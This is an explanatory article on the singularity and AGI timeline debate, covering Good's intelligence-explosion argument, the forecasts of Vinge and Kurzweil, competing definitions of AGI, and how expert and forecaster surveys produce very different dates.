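# The "Singularity" and the AGI timeline debate

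## What do "singularity", "AGI" and "timeline" mean?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Specialist software such as AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, is not AGI because it excels at only one task. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The singularity is a supposed point after which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow. The route most writers have in mind is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each round of progress speeds up the next. A timeline, in this debate, is a probability distribution over the date of a defined milestone, though forecasters and journalists often reduce it to a single year.

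The idea predates most of the technology. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a chronology of early writing on the subject, includes a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing argued that thinking machines, once begun, would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing's passage gave no mechanism for a runaway, but a statistician described one in 1959 and named it an "intelligence explosion" six years later.

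### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Most of what I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote about was memory and meaning, and how a brain might store them. The famous argument takes up a few sentences near the start. Set out as numbered steps, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
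2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. (Good leaves this step unspoken.)
5. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

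Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition. If people managed to build the first machine, something far better than people at building machines should be able to improve on it. Step 4, the explosion, depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the one before. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument has no premise about that difficulty.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If the first redesign takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never passes 24 months. Every later generation arrives within two years, which would be an explosion. If instead the easy improvements come first and each redesign takes 50% longer than the last, the times are 12, 18, 27 months and so on. The tenth generation is then more than a century away, even though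 the machines still improve themselves and every step of Good's argument up to the fourth still holds.

Good also considered whether a first ultraintelligent machine could be built. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good agreed that a merely average machine would be bad business, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no calculation for this guess about the gap between human-level intelligence and ultraintelligence, and a good deal of later disagreement is about the same gap.

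Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast has a definition, a deadline and a rough probability, which is more than many later forecasts contain. No one built the machine by the deadline. He expected it to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn by reinforcement and handle ordinary language with ease, and that description has aged much better. He was also less sure than his admirers sometimes suggest that the result would be good. He put the machine's value at perhaps a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative.

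### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann talked with his colleague Stanislaw Ulam about technology accelerating towards an "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, but he thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

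Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, and people can keep repeating "within thirty years" without ever being proved wrong. To avoid this ambiguity, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. These dates make his forecast easier to check, although "surprised" could mean he gave other dates a one in five chance or a one in a hundred chance.

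What he was forecasting was broader than AGI. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a single entity
- links between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves become superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be a much easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people. He also supplied a premise Good had left out, that the new intelligences would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He argued by analogy that humans solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run through possibilities in their heads, and that faster minds would extend this advantage.

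The dates rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Vinge acknowledged that this might be a weak basis. Most participants at a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if the second minority was right, there might never be a singularity. Hardware progress would instead level off in the early 2000s, and people would probably look back on the period as a golden age.

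Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has worked on AI for over sixty years, predicts two events that people often confuse. He expects an AI to pass the Turing test in 2029, meaning that it can converse by text so that nobody can tell it from a human being. He made that prediction in 1999 and repeated it in 2005, as he recounts in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He expects the Singularity itself in 2045. He bases his reasoning on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so computing gets exponentially cheaper. *The Singularity is Nearer* reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is thirteen and a half doublings, or roughly one every sixteen months.

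*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, tries to reconstruct how Kurzweil's 2005 book gets from a price curve to the year 2045. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world was already spending more than 10¹¹ dollars a year on computation, which at that future price would buy 10²⁵ computations per second. If the curve continues to the mid-2040s, a year's new hardware would have a billion times the power of all human intelligence today. AI Impacts asks why the threshold should be a billion, an objection that is hard to answer. The number might serve as an upper limit on how long disruption could take, but the calculation doesn't explain why the events Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would not already amount to a profound transformation. Even if the curve is sound, the date may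 be arbitrary, because someone has to decide which point on the curve to call the Singularity.

Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity has changed slightly. On the website for his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes the merger of people with their technology as only the precursor. The Singularity itself comes when nonbiological intelligence redesigns itself so fast that unenhanced humans can no longer follow. In his 2024 book, he defines the Singularity as the merger itself, with brains connected to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. He gives the date as 2045 in both.

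Kurzweil stresses that the term is a metaphor. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as when one divides by zero. Exponential growth never reaches such a point, because it stays finite however steep it gets. The example above, with its halving redesign times, does contain a true singularity, since the number of generations goes to infinity at month 24, but no physical machine could keep halving its redesign time. Kurzweil uses the word to describe our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our present minds, and he expects people to enhance their own thinking quickly enough to adapt.

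### Expecting one without the others

AGI refers to the range of things an AI can do, superintelligence to how far it surpasses people, and the singularity to how fast change happens. By definition, an AI far better than the best people at virtually everything is also an AGI, but any other link between the three terms needs an argument. Muehlhauser (2012) and his co-author Anna Salamon therefore treat the links as separate claims. One is that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. Another is that, if it comes, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. Someone can consistently accept the first claim and doubt the second.

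AI could match good professionals at every kind of desk work while further progress still depended on chip factories, laboratory experiments and power stations that take as long to build and run as they do now. That would be AGI without a singularity, and possibly without superintelligence for a long time. A system could also surpass everyone, yet improve slowly because each improvement to itself is harder than the last, as in the slow version of the calculation above. It would be a superintelligence, but people could still follow the changes in the world. Vinge's biological route would produce a singularity without an artificial mind.

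People who expect the whole sequence disagree widely about how far apart its stages will be. Vinge had little doubt that once machines matched human intelligence, more intelligent beings would follow shortly. Kurzweil predicts a gap of sixteen years between a machine passing the Turing test and the Singularity. Others decline to give a date. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation focused mainly on the intelligence explosion, wrote that it did not know when one would occur. It shared much of Kurzweil's vocabulary but rejected his method, suspecting that AI was a software problem that needed new insight and that Moore's law (the long trend towards cheaper and denser chips) would not solve it.

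### What would count as AGI

Most current forecasts use the term "AGI", so its definition matters most, but there is no agreed one. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), a critical study of how the industry talks about AGI, lists several researchers who dispute the concept itself. The working definitions differ in ways that are easy to miss until one applies them to a particular machine.

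Suppose an imaginary system, the Clerk, does the desk work of every profession about as well as an average member of that profession. It costs ten times a human wage to run, has no body, and keeps no memory of a client after the job is over. Is the Clerk an AGI?

The Clerk would probably not count as AGI under OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Clerk only matches humans. The charter also makes no exception for physical work, so a system that works only on a computer might not qualify, however capable it was. But the charter sets no price limit, so the Clerk's running costs would not count against it.

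*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A general system about as good as an unskilled person is an "Emerging AGI", and the researchers put the ChatGPT of 2023 at this level. One that matches the median skilled adult is a "Competent AGI". The Clerk has a fair claim to that level, though its poor memory might count against it, since the researchers also expect a general system to learn new skills. The next three levels are for systems that reach the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile, and better performance than any human. Under this scheme, whether AGI is here depends on which level is meant.

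In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors instead ask whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for ten broad cognitive abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence. The Clerk fails at one of these, storing new long-term memories, even if every client is satisfied. A system could also pass the test without earning anyone money, since it covers abilities, not jobs or prices.

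The most demanding of the four is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of predictions by AI experts and practised forecasters. It requires a commercially available system that, in *every* primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The Clerk fails on both quality and price. A system that beat nearly every professional in nearly every occupation would also fail if it did badly in just one, such as court interpreting. A footnote in the same report sets a different bar, that the AI must outperform the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it is no surprise that definitions also vary between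 interviews.

In 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. According to the trade publication R&D World (2026), his working definition was an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app which goes viral for a while and then fades. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on its own. One lucky product would satisfy this definition, even if the agent were hopeless at law, medicine and bookkeeping. Huang acknowledged the limits of his claim, putting the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. Building a company like Nvidia takes management, engineering, finance and law over many years, which is much closer to what the institute's test is meant to measure.

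Huang's claim is compatible with forecasts of AGI in 2050 because he lowered the standard for AGI to one he believed present systems already met. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was using a higher standard when he said that he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He meant AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer, though with uneven quality, and the Clerk might well qualify. His percentage is an estimate of how much of the progress toward AGI has been made, not a probability.

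### What a timeline is

A forecaster who sticks to one definition still doesn't know the year, so her honest answer is a set of probabilities across a range of years. Here is an invented example.

| Year | Chance in each year | Chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 2% |
| 2028 | 5% | 7% |
| 2029 | 8% | 15% |
| 2030 | 10% | 25% |
| 2031 | 7% | 32% |
| 2032 | 5% | 37% |
| 2033–2036 | 4% | 53% |
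| 2037–2045 | 2% | 71% |
| 2046–2064 | 1% | 90% |
| Later, or never | (10% in all) | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year for AGI, is 2030. The median, the first year by which she gives AGI at least an even chance of arriving, is 2036. She does not give it a 90% chance until 2064. A journalist could cite the same table to report that she expects AGI in 2030, in 2036 or by 2064.

The mode is the most misleading of these. She considers 2030 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, yet she gives a 75% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of that year. This is because AGI can't arrive in the past but could be delayed for decades, so her probability spreads further after 2030 than before it. If 2030 passes without AGI, she hasn't been proved wrong, since she thought that outcome likely. She also can't give an average date, because part of her probability is on "never", which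 has no year to include in the average.

This is why "AGI in 2030" is only part of a forecast. It could mean a 10% chance in that year, a 25% chance by then, or, from another forecaster, a 90% chance by then. It could also refer to Huang's billion-dollar app or to a system that beats nine in ten professionals at every desk job. A complete forecast that somebody could check would be something like "a 25% chance by the end of 2030 that a commercially available system passes the Forecasting Research Institute's test".

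A published median can depend on a further condition that isn't obvious. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its experts how likely it was that most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked when this would happen, *supposing that it does*. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100. If we treat the answers as one person's, the overall probability is 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in the late 2050s, most of a decade after the published median. This correction is rough, since medians taken across many people don't multiply neatly.

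## How far apart are the forecasts, and who makes them?

Forecasts published since late 2025 put human-level AI anywhere between the present and the end of the century. They come from company executives, researchers, volunteers on forecasting websites, members of the public, and superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments). The executives' dates in the table come from a summary by the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) and the Romanian news site Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), reported the surveys of researchers. Metaculus is a website that pools predictions from anyone who submits one.

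| Who | When they answered | Milestone | Median year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | By late 2025 | Human-level AI | 2026–2029 (stated dates) | Wladawsky-Berger |
| About 1,800 online forecasters | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 2028 | Metaculus |
| 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 | Playtech |
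| About 1,900 online forecasters | July 2026 | First "general AI system" | 2032 | Metaculus |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 | Survey of summit attendees |
| Members of the public | April–May 2026 | AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2037 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Portfolio |
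| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts | April–May 2026 | Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 | Portfolio |

Most of these people were forecasting different events, so the order of the rows is a poor guide to who expects faster progress. The public's 2037 is for an AI that succeeds four times out of five on software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, a much easier milestone than the one the experts dated to 2050. The experts on the same panel expected the easier milestone by 2030, seven years before the public, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028.

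### Company leaders and other early dates

The executives attach no probability to their range of 2026 to 2029, so if there is no human-level AI by 2030, nobody will be able to say how wrong they were.

Some of them now talk more about whether AGI has arrived than about when it will. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already declared AGI achieved, by his own low standard. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hinted that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article (Insider.gr, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further and writes that the singularity is in its early stages. He defines it as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. His example is an automated system that proved a mathematical conjecture on the third day of a run.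 A proof-checking program accepted every step, but people still had to understand the proof. Clark's definition is loose, because no scientist has been able to follow all of science for a very long time. That makes it hard to say when his singularity would have begun, or whether AI began it.

Executives have seen systems that outsiders haven't, but they also need investors to believe those systems will be very valuable. That incentive can't fully explain early dates, because people with no AI to sell give them too. The Metaculus medians in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the more demanding "general AI system". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes detailed timelines, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

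People who work on the dangers of AI also expect AGI fairly soon. Organisers surveyed attendees of a summit on existential security in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers shared. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the mean was 2034. They are well informed, but someone who thought AGI was a century off would have had less reason to make a career of its risks or attend the summit.

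The 103 researchers in the Playtech report answered an online poll by the publication Cybernews in the first nine days of October 2026. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. The median answer was three to five years, so the table gives 2029–2031. More than half (52.4%) also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought AGI was either here or due within five years, at least 18% gave both answers. Some of them must therefore either expect a breakthrough that nobody has made yet or count relatively modest advances as fundamental. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points on a figure like 52.4%, and online polls are rarely random samples.

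### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts asked AI researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the latest results 21 months later, in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so the answers predate every model released in 2025 or 2026.

The survey's best-known milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) tells researchers to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so a machine counts as soon as somebody could build it, even if no employer ever buys one. Respondents must also assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work. A second milestone is full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation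 better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 round included full automation of labor (FAOL). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median researcher gave it a 50% chance of happening within 100 years. That figure is the median of the raw answers, whereas the other figures come from curves fitted to the answers and then combined.

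AI Impacts, which ran the survey, published both figures for 2022. Its first report on that round, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gave 2059. Its page on the 2023 survey gives 2060 for the 2022 round, which fits its later statement that the date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Rounding or a small change in the curve-fitting could explain the one-year difference, which doesn't affect any conclusion.

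A more important trap is confusing a forecast date with the time left until it. In 2022, AI Impacts described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six of those eight years had simply passed, and the date had moved by only two. Across the whole series, from 2016 to 2024, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop were time passing, and the other 19 reflect a change in the answers. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The release of ChatGPT between them is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also widened its pool from authors at two publication venues to authors at six, and the different mix of researchers could account for some of the jump.

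For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts warns that its sample probably contains too few people from frontier companies, the firms building the most advanced models, because those companies publish less and less at those venues. If the missing researchers share their employers' expectations, a fuller sample would give a date earlier than 2042, but the survey can't show how much earlier.

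With a 10% response rate, people who are enthusiastic or worried about AI may have been more likely to reply than others. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. Katja Grace, who led the survey, defends its method in *FAQ*. She replies that the invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", that AI Impacts pays people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered a first question in 2023 reached the end. Only about one in ten said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Her arguments are mainly about the survey's extinction figures, but one of her checks is relevant to the dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate in 2023, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for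 this would make the headline year earlier. The biases that AI Impacts has been able to identify mostly suggest that its dates are somewhat late, which would be surprising if the survey had mainly attracted alarmists.

Researchers have been much less willing to forecast a singularity. In the 2016 survey, 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, and 50% thought it unlikely. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

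### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

The 2024 researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* (HLMI) by 2042 and every *occupation* (full automation) by 2098, 56 years later. But full automation should come no later than HLMI, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, there should be no occupation left that they can't do. Full automation might even come earlier, since some tasks aren't part of anyone's job.

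AI Impacts assigns versions of its questions at random, so a more cautious group of respondents on one question is unlikely to explain the gap. It has shrunk from more than a century in 2022 to 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024. AI Impacts says it doesn't know the cause, but suggests that, as far as the two milestones are the same event, the difference must come from how the question is asked. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that respondents may expect people to bar machines from at least one job, or expect some person somewhere to go on working. A society might insist on human judges, for example. But a ban on robot judges would affect adoption, and the question is about whether machines *could* do the work, so if Mowshowitz is right, many researchers answered a different question from the one they were asked.

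Forecasts may also differ because the two phrases bring different things to mind. "Every task" can sound like one very capable machine, while "every occupation" prompts people to look for exceptions, and a researcher who thinks of a midwife or a plumber may add decades to their forecast.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) plots what each researcher's answers in the 2023 survey implied for particular years. For 2080 and 2100, the forecasts of full automation form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The survey's official year for a 50% chance, 2116, therefore results largely from averaging people who are nearly sure that full automation will be possible by 2100 with people who are nearly sure it won't, rather than from a shared view that the odds are about even around then. The answers about tasks are also spread out, but they don't form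 two clusters.

The same survey therefore gives two answers, more than half a century apart, to when AI researchers expect machines to be capable of all human work. Adamczewski found that the earlier answer, 2042, gets far more coverage. There is a case for favoring it, because it is the answer to the simplest form of the question, but reporting it alone leaves out the best evidence that researchers' answers on this subject are unstable.

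### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and used the demanding definition of AGI described earlier, under which one system must beat nine in ten professionals at every kind of desk job.

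The superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median year for it is 2047, and the experts' is 2050. The experts' range of 2039 to 2065 (from a 25% chance to a 75% chance) shows how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree with each other. The three-year difference between the groups matters little compared with that 26-year range.

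These dates are surprising when compared with those from AI Impacts. HLMI covers every task, including physical work, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The institute's AGI need not do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and can cost five times a human wage. A machine that met the first definition would easily meet the second, provided that it was sold and the panel noticed it. Yet the researchers gave 2042 for HLMI, while the panel gave 2050 for AGI, even after excluding the chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The researchers also answered sixteen months earlier, before a period of rapid progress. Differences in the people and the questions evidently outweigh a large difference in what the machine has to do.

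The institute also asked the panel how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale ranks electricity as a technology of the century and agriculture as one of the millennium, with the rise of humans at the top. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching the level of agriculture and an 11% chance of reaching that of the rise of humans, or 35% together. But the forecasts of an 80% chance that AGI ever comes and, if it does, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians don't compare exactly, but the experts seem to think AI could change the world as much as farming did without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

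Unusually, the panel itself judges the AGI question, because no accepted test for AGI could settle the forecast. A forecaster therefore has to predict what other panellists will say as well as what machines will do. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks half the panel will take ten years to admit it, should answer 2045. Someone who expects an impressive product to convince the panel too early should give a date before she expects real AGI.

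The institute misreported the answers to this type of question in an earlier LEAP wave. It had described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including "rapid" progress, and asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled each one. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would happen, and others, including Wladawsky-Berger in his summary, repeated the mistake.

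An expected share of votes is not a probability. Take three invented experts who each enter 23% for a panel of 100 people:

- The first is certain that exactly 23 panellists will choose "rapid". She gives no chance at all of a majority.
- The second thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it, and that otherwise nobody will. He gives a 23% chance of a majority.
- The third gives a 45% chance that 51 panellists will choose it, and otherwise expects none. She gives a 45% chance of a majority.

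So the 23% fits almost any view from "impossible" to "nearly as likely as not". Critics, including the blogger titotal, pointed this out, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected version says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The 2026 question about AGI avoids the error. Its 80% is a real probability because it is the chance of a single event, *more than half* the panel agreeing. But that event is a verdict by the panel, and the headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the panel, the definition and the condition.

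### How selection changes the year

An older survey most clearly illustrates how the choice of respondents can affect forecasts. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They also called this HLMI, although AI Impacts later set a much higher bar under the same name. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of that point.

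| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

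The overall median of 2040 matches that of the AGI conference group, while the other three groups all gave 2048 or later. People at the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied, because they cared about the subject and many knew the organisers. Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence. The overall median therefore mainly reflects this group's views. The groups differed even more on superintelligence, which the AGI group thought very likely within thirty years and the most-cited authors thought about as likely as not.

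A different audience could give a very different answer. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, organisers asked when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. In unpublished results obtained by Müller and Bostrom, 41% of the 123 respondents said more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Six years later, Müller and Bostrom asked in their own survey when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, and only seven of 170 people answered "never". The 2006 question seems to demand more, and the audiences also differed, so it's impossible to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

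### How wording changes the year

AI Impacts can separate the two because it randomly varies the wording within one survey. It asks half its respondents in what years the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled forecast would give consistent answers under either wording.

In 2023, the two versions of the question produced dates 20 years apart. Among those asked to name a year, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2043. Among those asked to name a probability, the median chance was only 30% by 2043 and didn't reach 50% until 2063. Adamczewski notes that asking for probabilities consistently produces later forecasts throughout the survey. AI Impacts combines the answers to both versions to get its figure of 2047. It could have published a date close to 2043 or 2063 from equally good data if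 it had used only one version.

This is a reason to doubt any survey that asks the question only one way. Many researchers who give a date for a 50% chance probably don't have a probability curve in mind. They make one up when asked, and the form of the question influences the result. Their answers still contain information, since the shift towards earlier dates since 2016 appears in a series whose wording has barely changed. The trend in a repeated survey is therefore easier to trust than the particular year it reports.

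### How combining the answers changes the year

Averaging hundreds of forecasts into one date is misleading, because forecasts can't be earlier than the present but can be very far in the future. In the 2023 survey, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years because of a few enormous answers, while the median was 70 years. The skew was smaller in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which allowed years up to 5000 and had a mean of 2081 and a median of 2040.

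AI Impacts avoids this by averaging probabilities. It fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, takes the mean of all the curves in each year, and reports the year in which that mean passes 50%. Adamczewski tried the median of the curves instead. An invented panel of five researchers shows the difference:

| | Individual forecasts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI by 2040 | 1%, 2%, 5%, 70%, 90% | 34% | 5% |
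| Chance of HLMI by 2100 | 10%, 60%, 95%, 99%, 100% | 73% | 95% |

For 2040, two confident people pull the mean far above what most of the panel thinks, and for 2100, one sceptic holds it down. These outliers don't pull the median, so it starts lower, rises faster and ends up looking more certain. The real data show the same pattern. Neither method is plainly correct, because the mean gives weight to minorities who might be right, while the median stops them from dominating. Adamczewski preferred the median mainly for convenience and rated his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low".

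A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. For two forecasts, this means multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root. Suppose that one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average barely moves, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean gives about 1.0%. However, a single forecast of 0% makes the result zero, however many others disagree. So many of the fitted curves in the AI Impacts data are at practically 0% or 100% in any given year that Adamczewski couldn't use this method without first altering the answers.

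His preferred summary uses the median and pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations. This puts the 50% chance at 2073, rather than the widely reported 2047 from the same survey. He recommends giving two points instead of either year alone: a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also shows that a quarter of the researchers gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, while another quarter gave it a chance above 60%.

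## How are the shortest forecasts built?

People who publish very early dates show their reasoning more often than survey respondents, who give only a date. They do so in calculations whose inputs anyone can change. They usually pick something measurable, guess how much of it AGI would need, and extend the trend until it reaches that amount. Kurzweil did this with computing power per dollar. More recent forecasters have used the computation needed to train an AI, the length of the jobs it can finish, how much it helps programmers, and AI companies' revenue.

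### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast human-level AI. No AI system was close to that level, so she used the brain as her guide, and her method became known as "biological anchors". The AI Futures Project's post *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the use of the brain as a guide to Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Shane Legg, who had all asked when computers would match the number of operations a brain performs each second. Cotra instead asked how much computation it would take to *train* something like a brain, which is a much bigger number because the system has to go through a whole education.

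The target then stays fixed while the computation people can afford keeps growing. It grows because companies spend more, chips get cheaper, and better algorithms get the same result from less computation. Cotra converted the gains from algorithms into an equivalent amount of extra computation. Forecasters call the combined total "effective compute".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a human-level AI takes 10³⁴ operations and that the largest training run so far used 10²⁶. If effective compute grows tenfold every two and a half years, it takes twenty years to close this gap of eight powers of ten. If the estimate of the operations needed is off by a factor of a thousand, the date moves seven and a half years earlier or later. An error of that size is easy to make, since Cotra's estimates ranged from the computation a brain does in one lifetime to the computation of all of evolution.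 She spread her probability across them and got a median of 2050.

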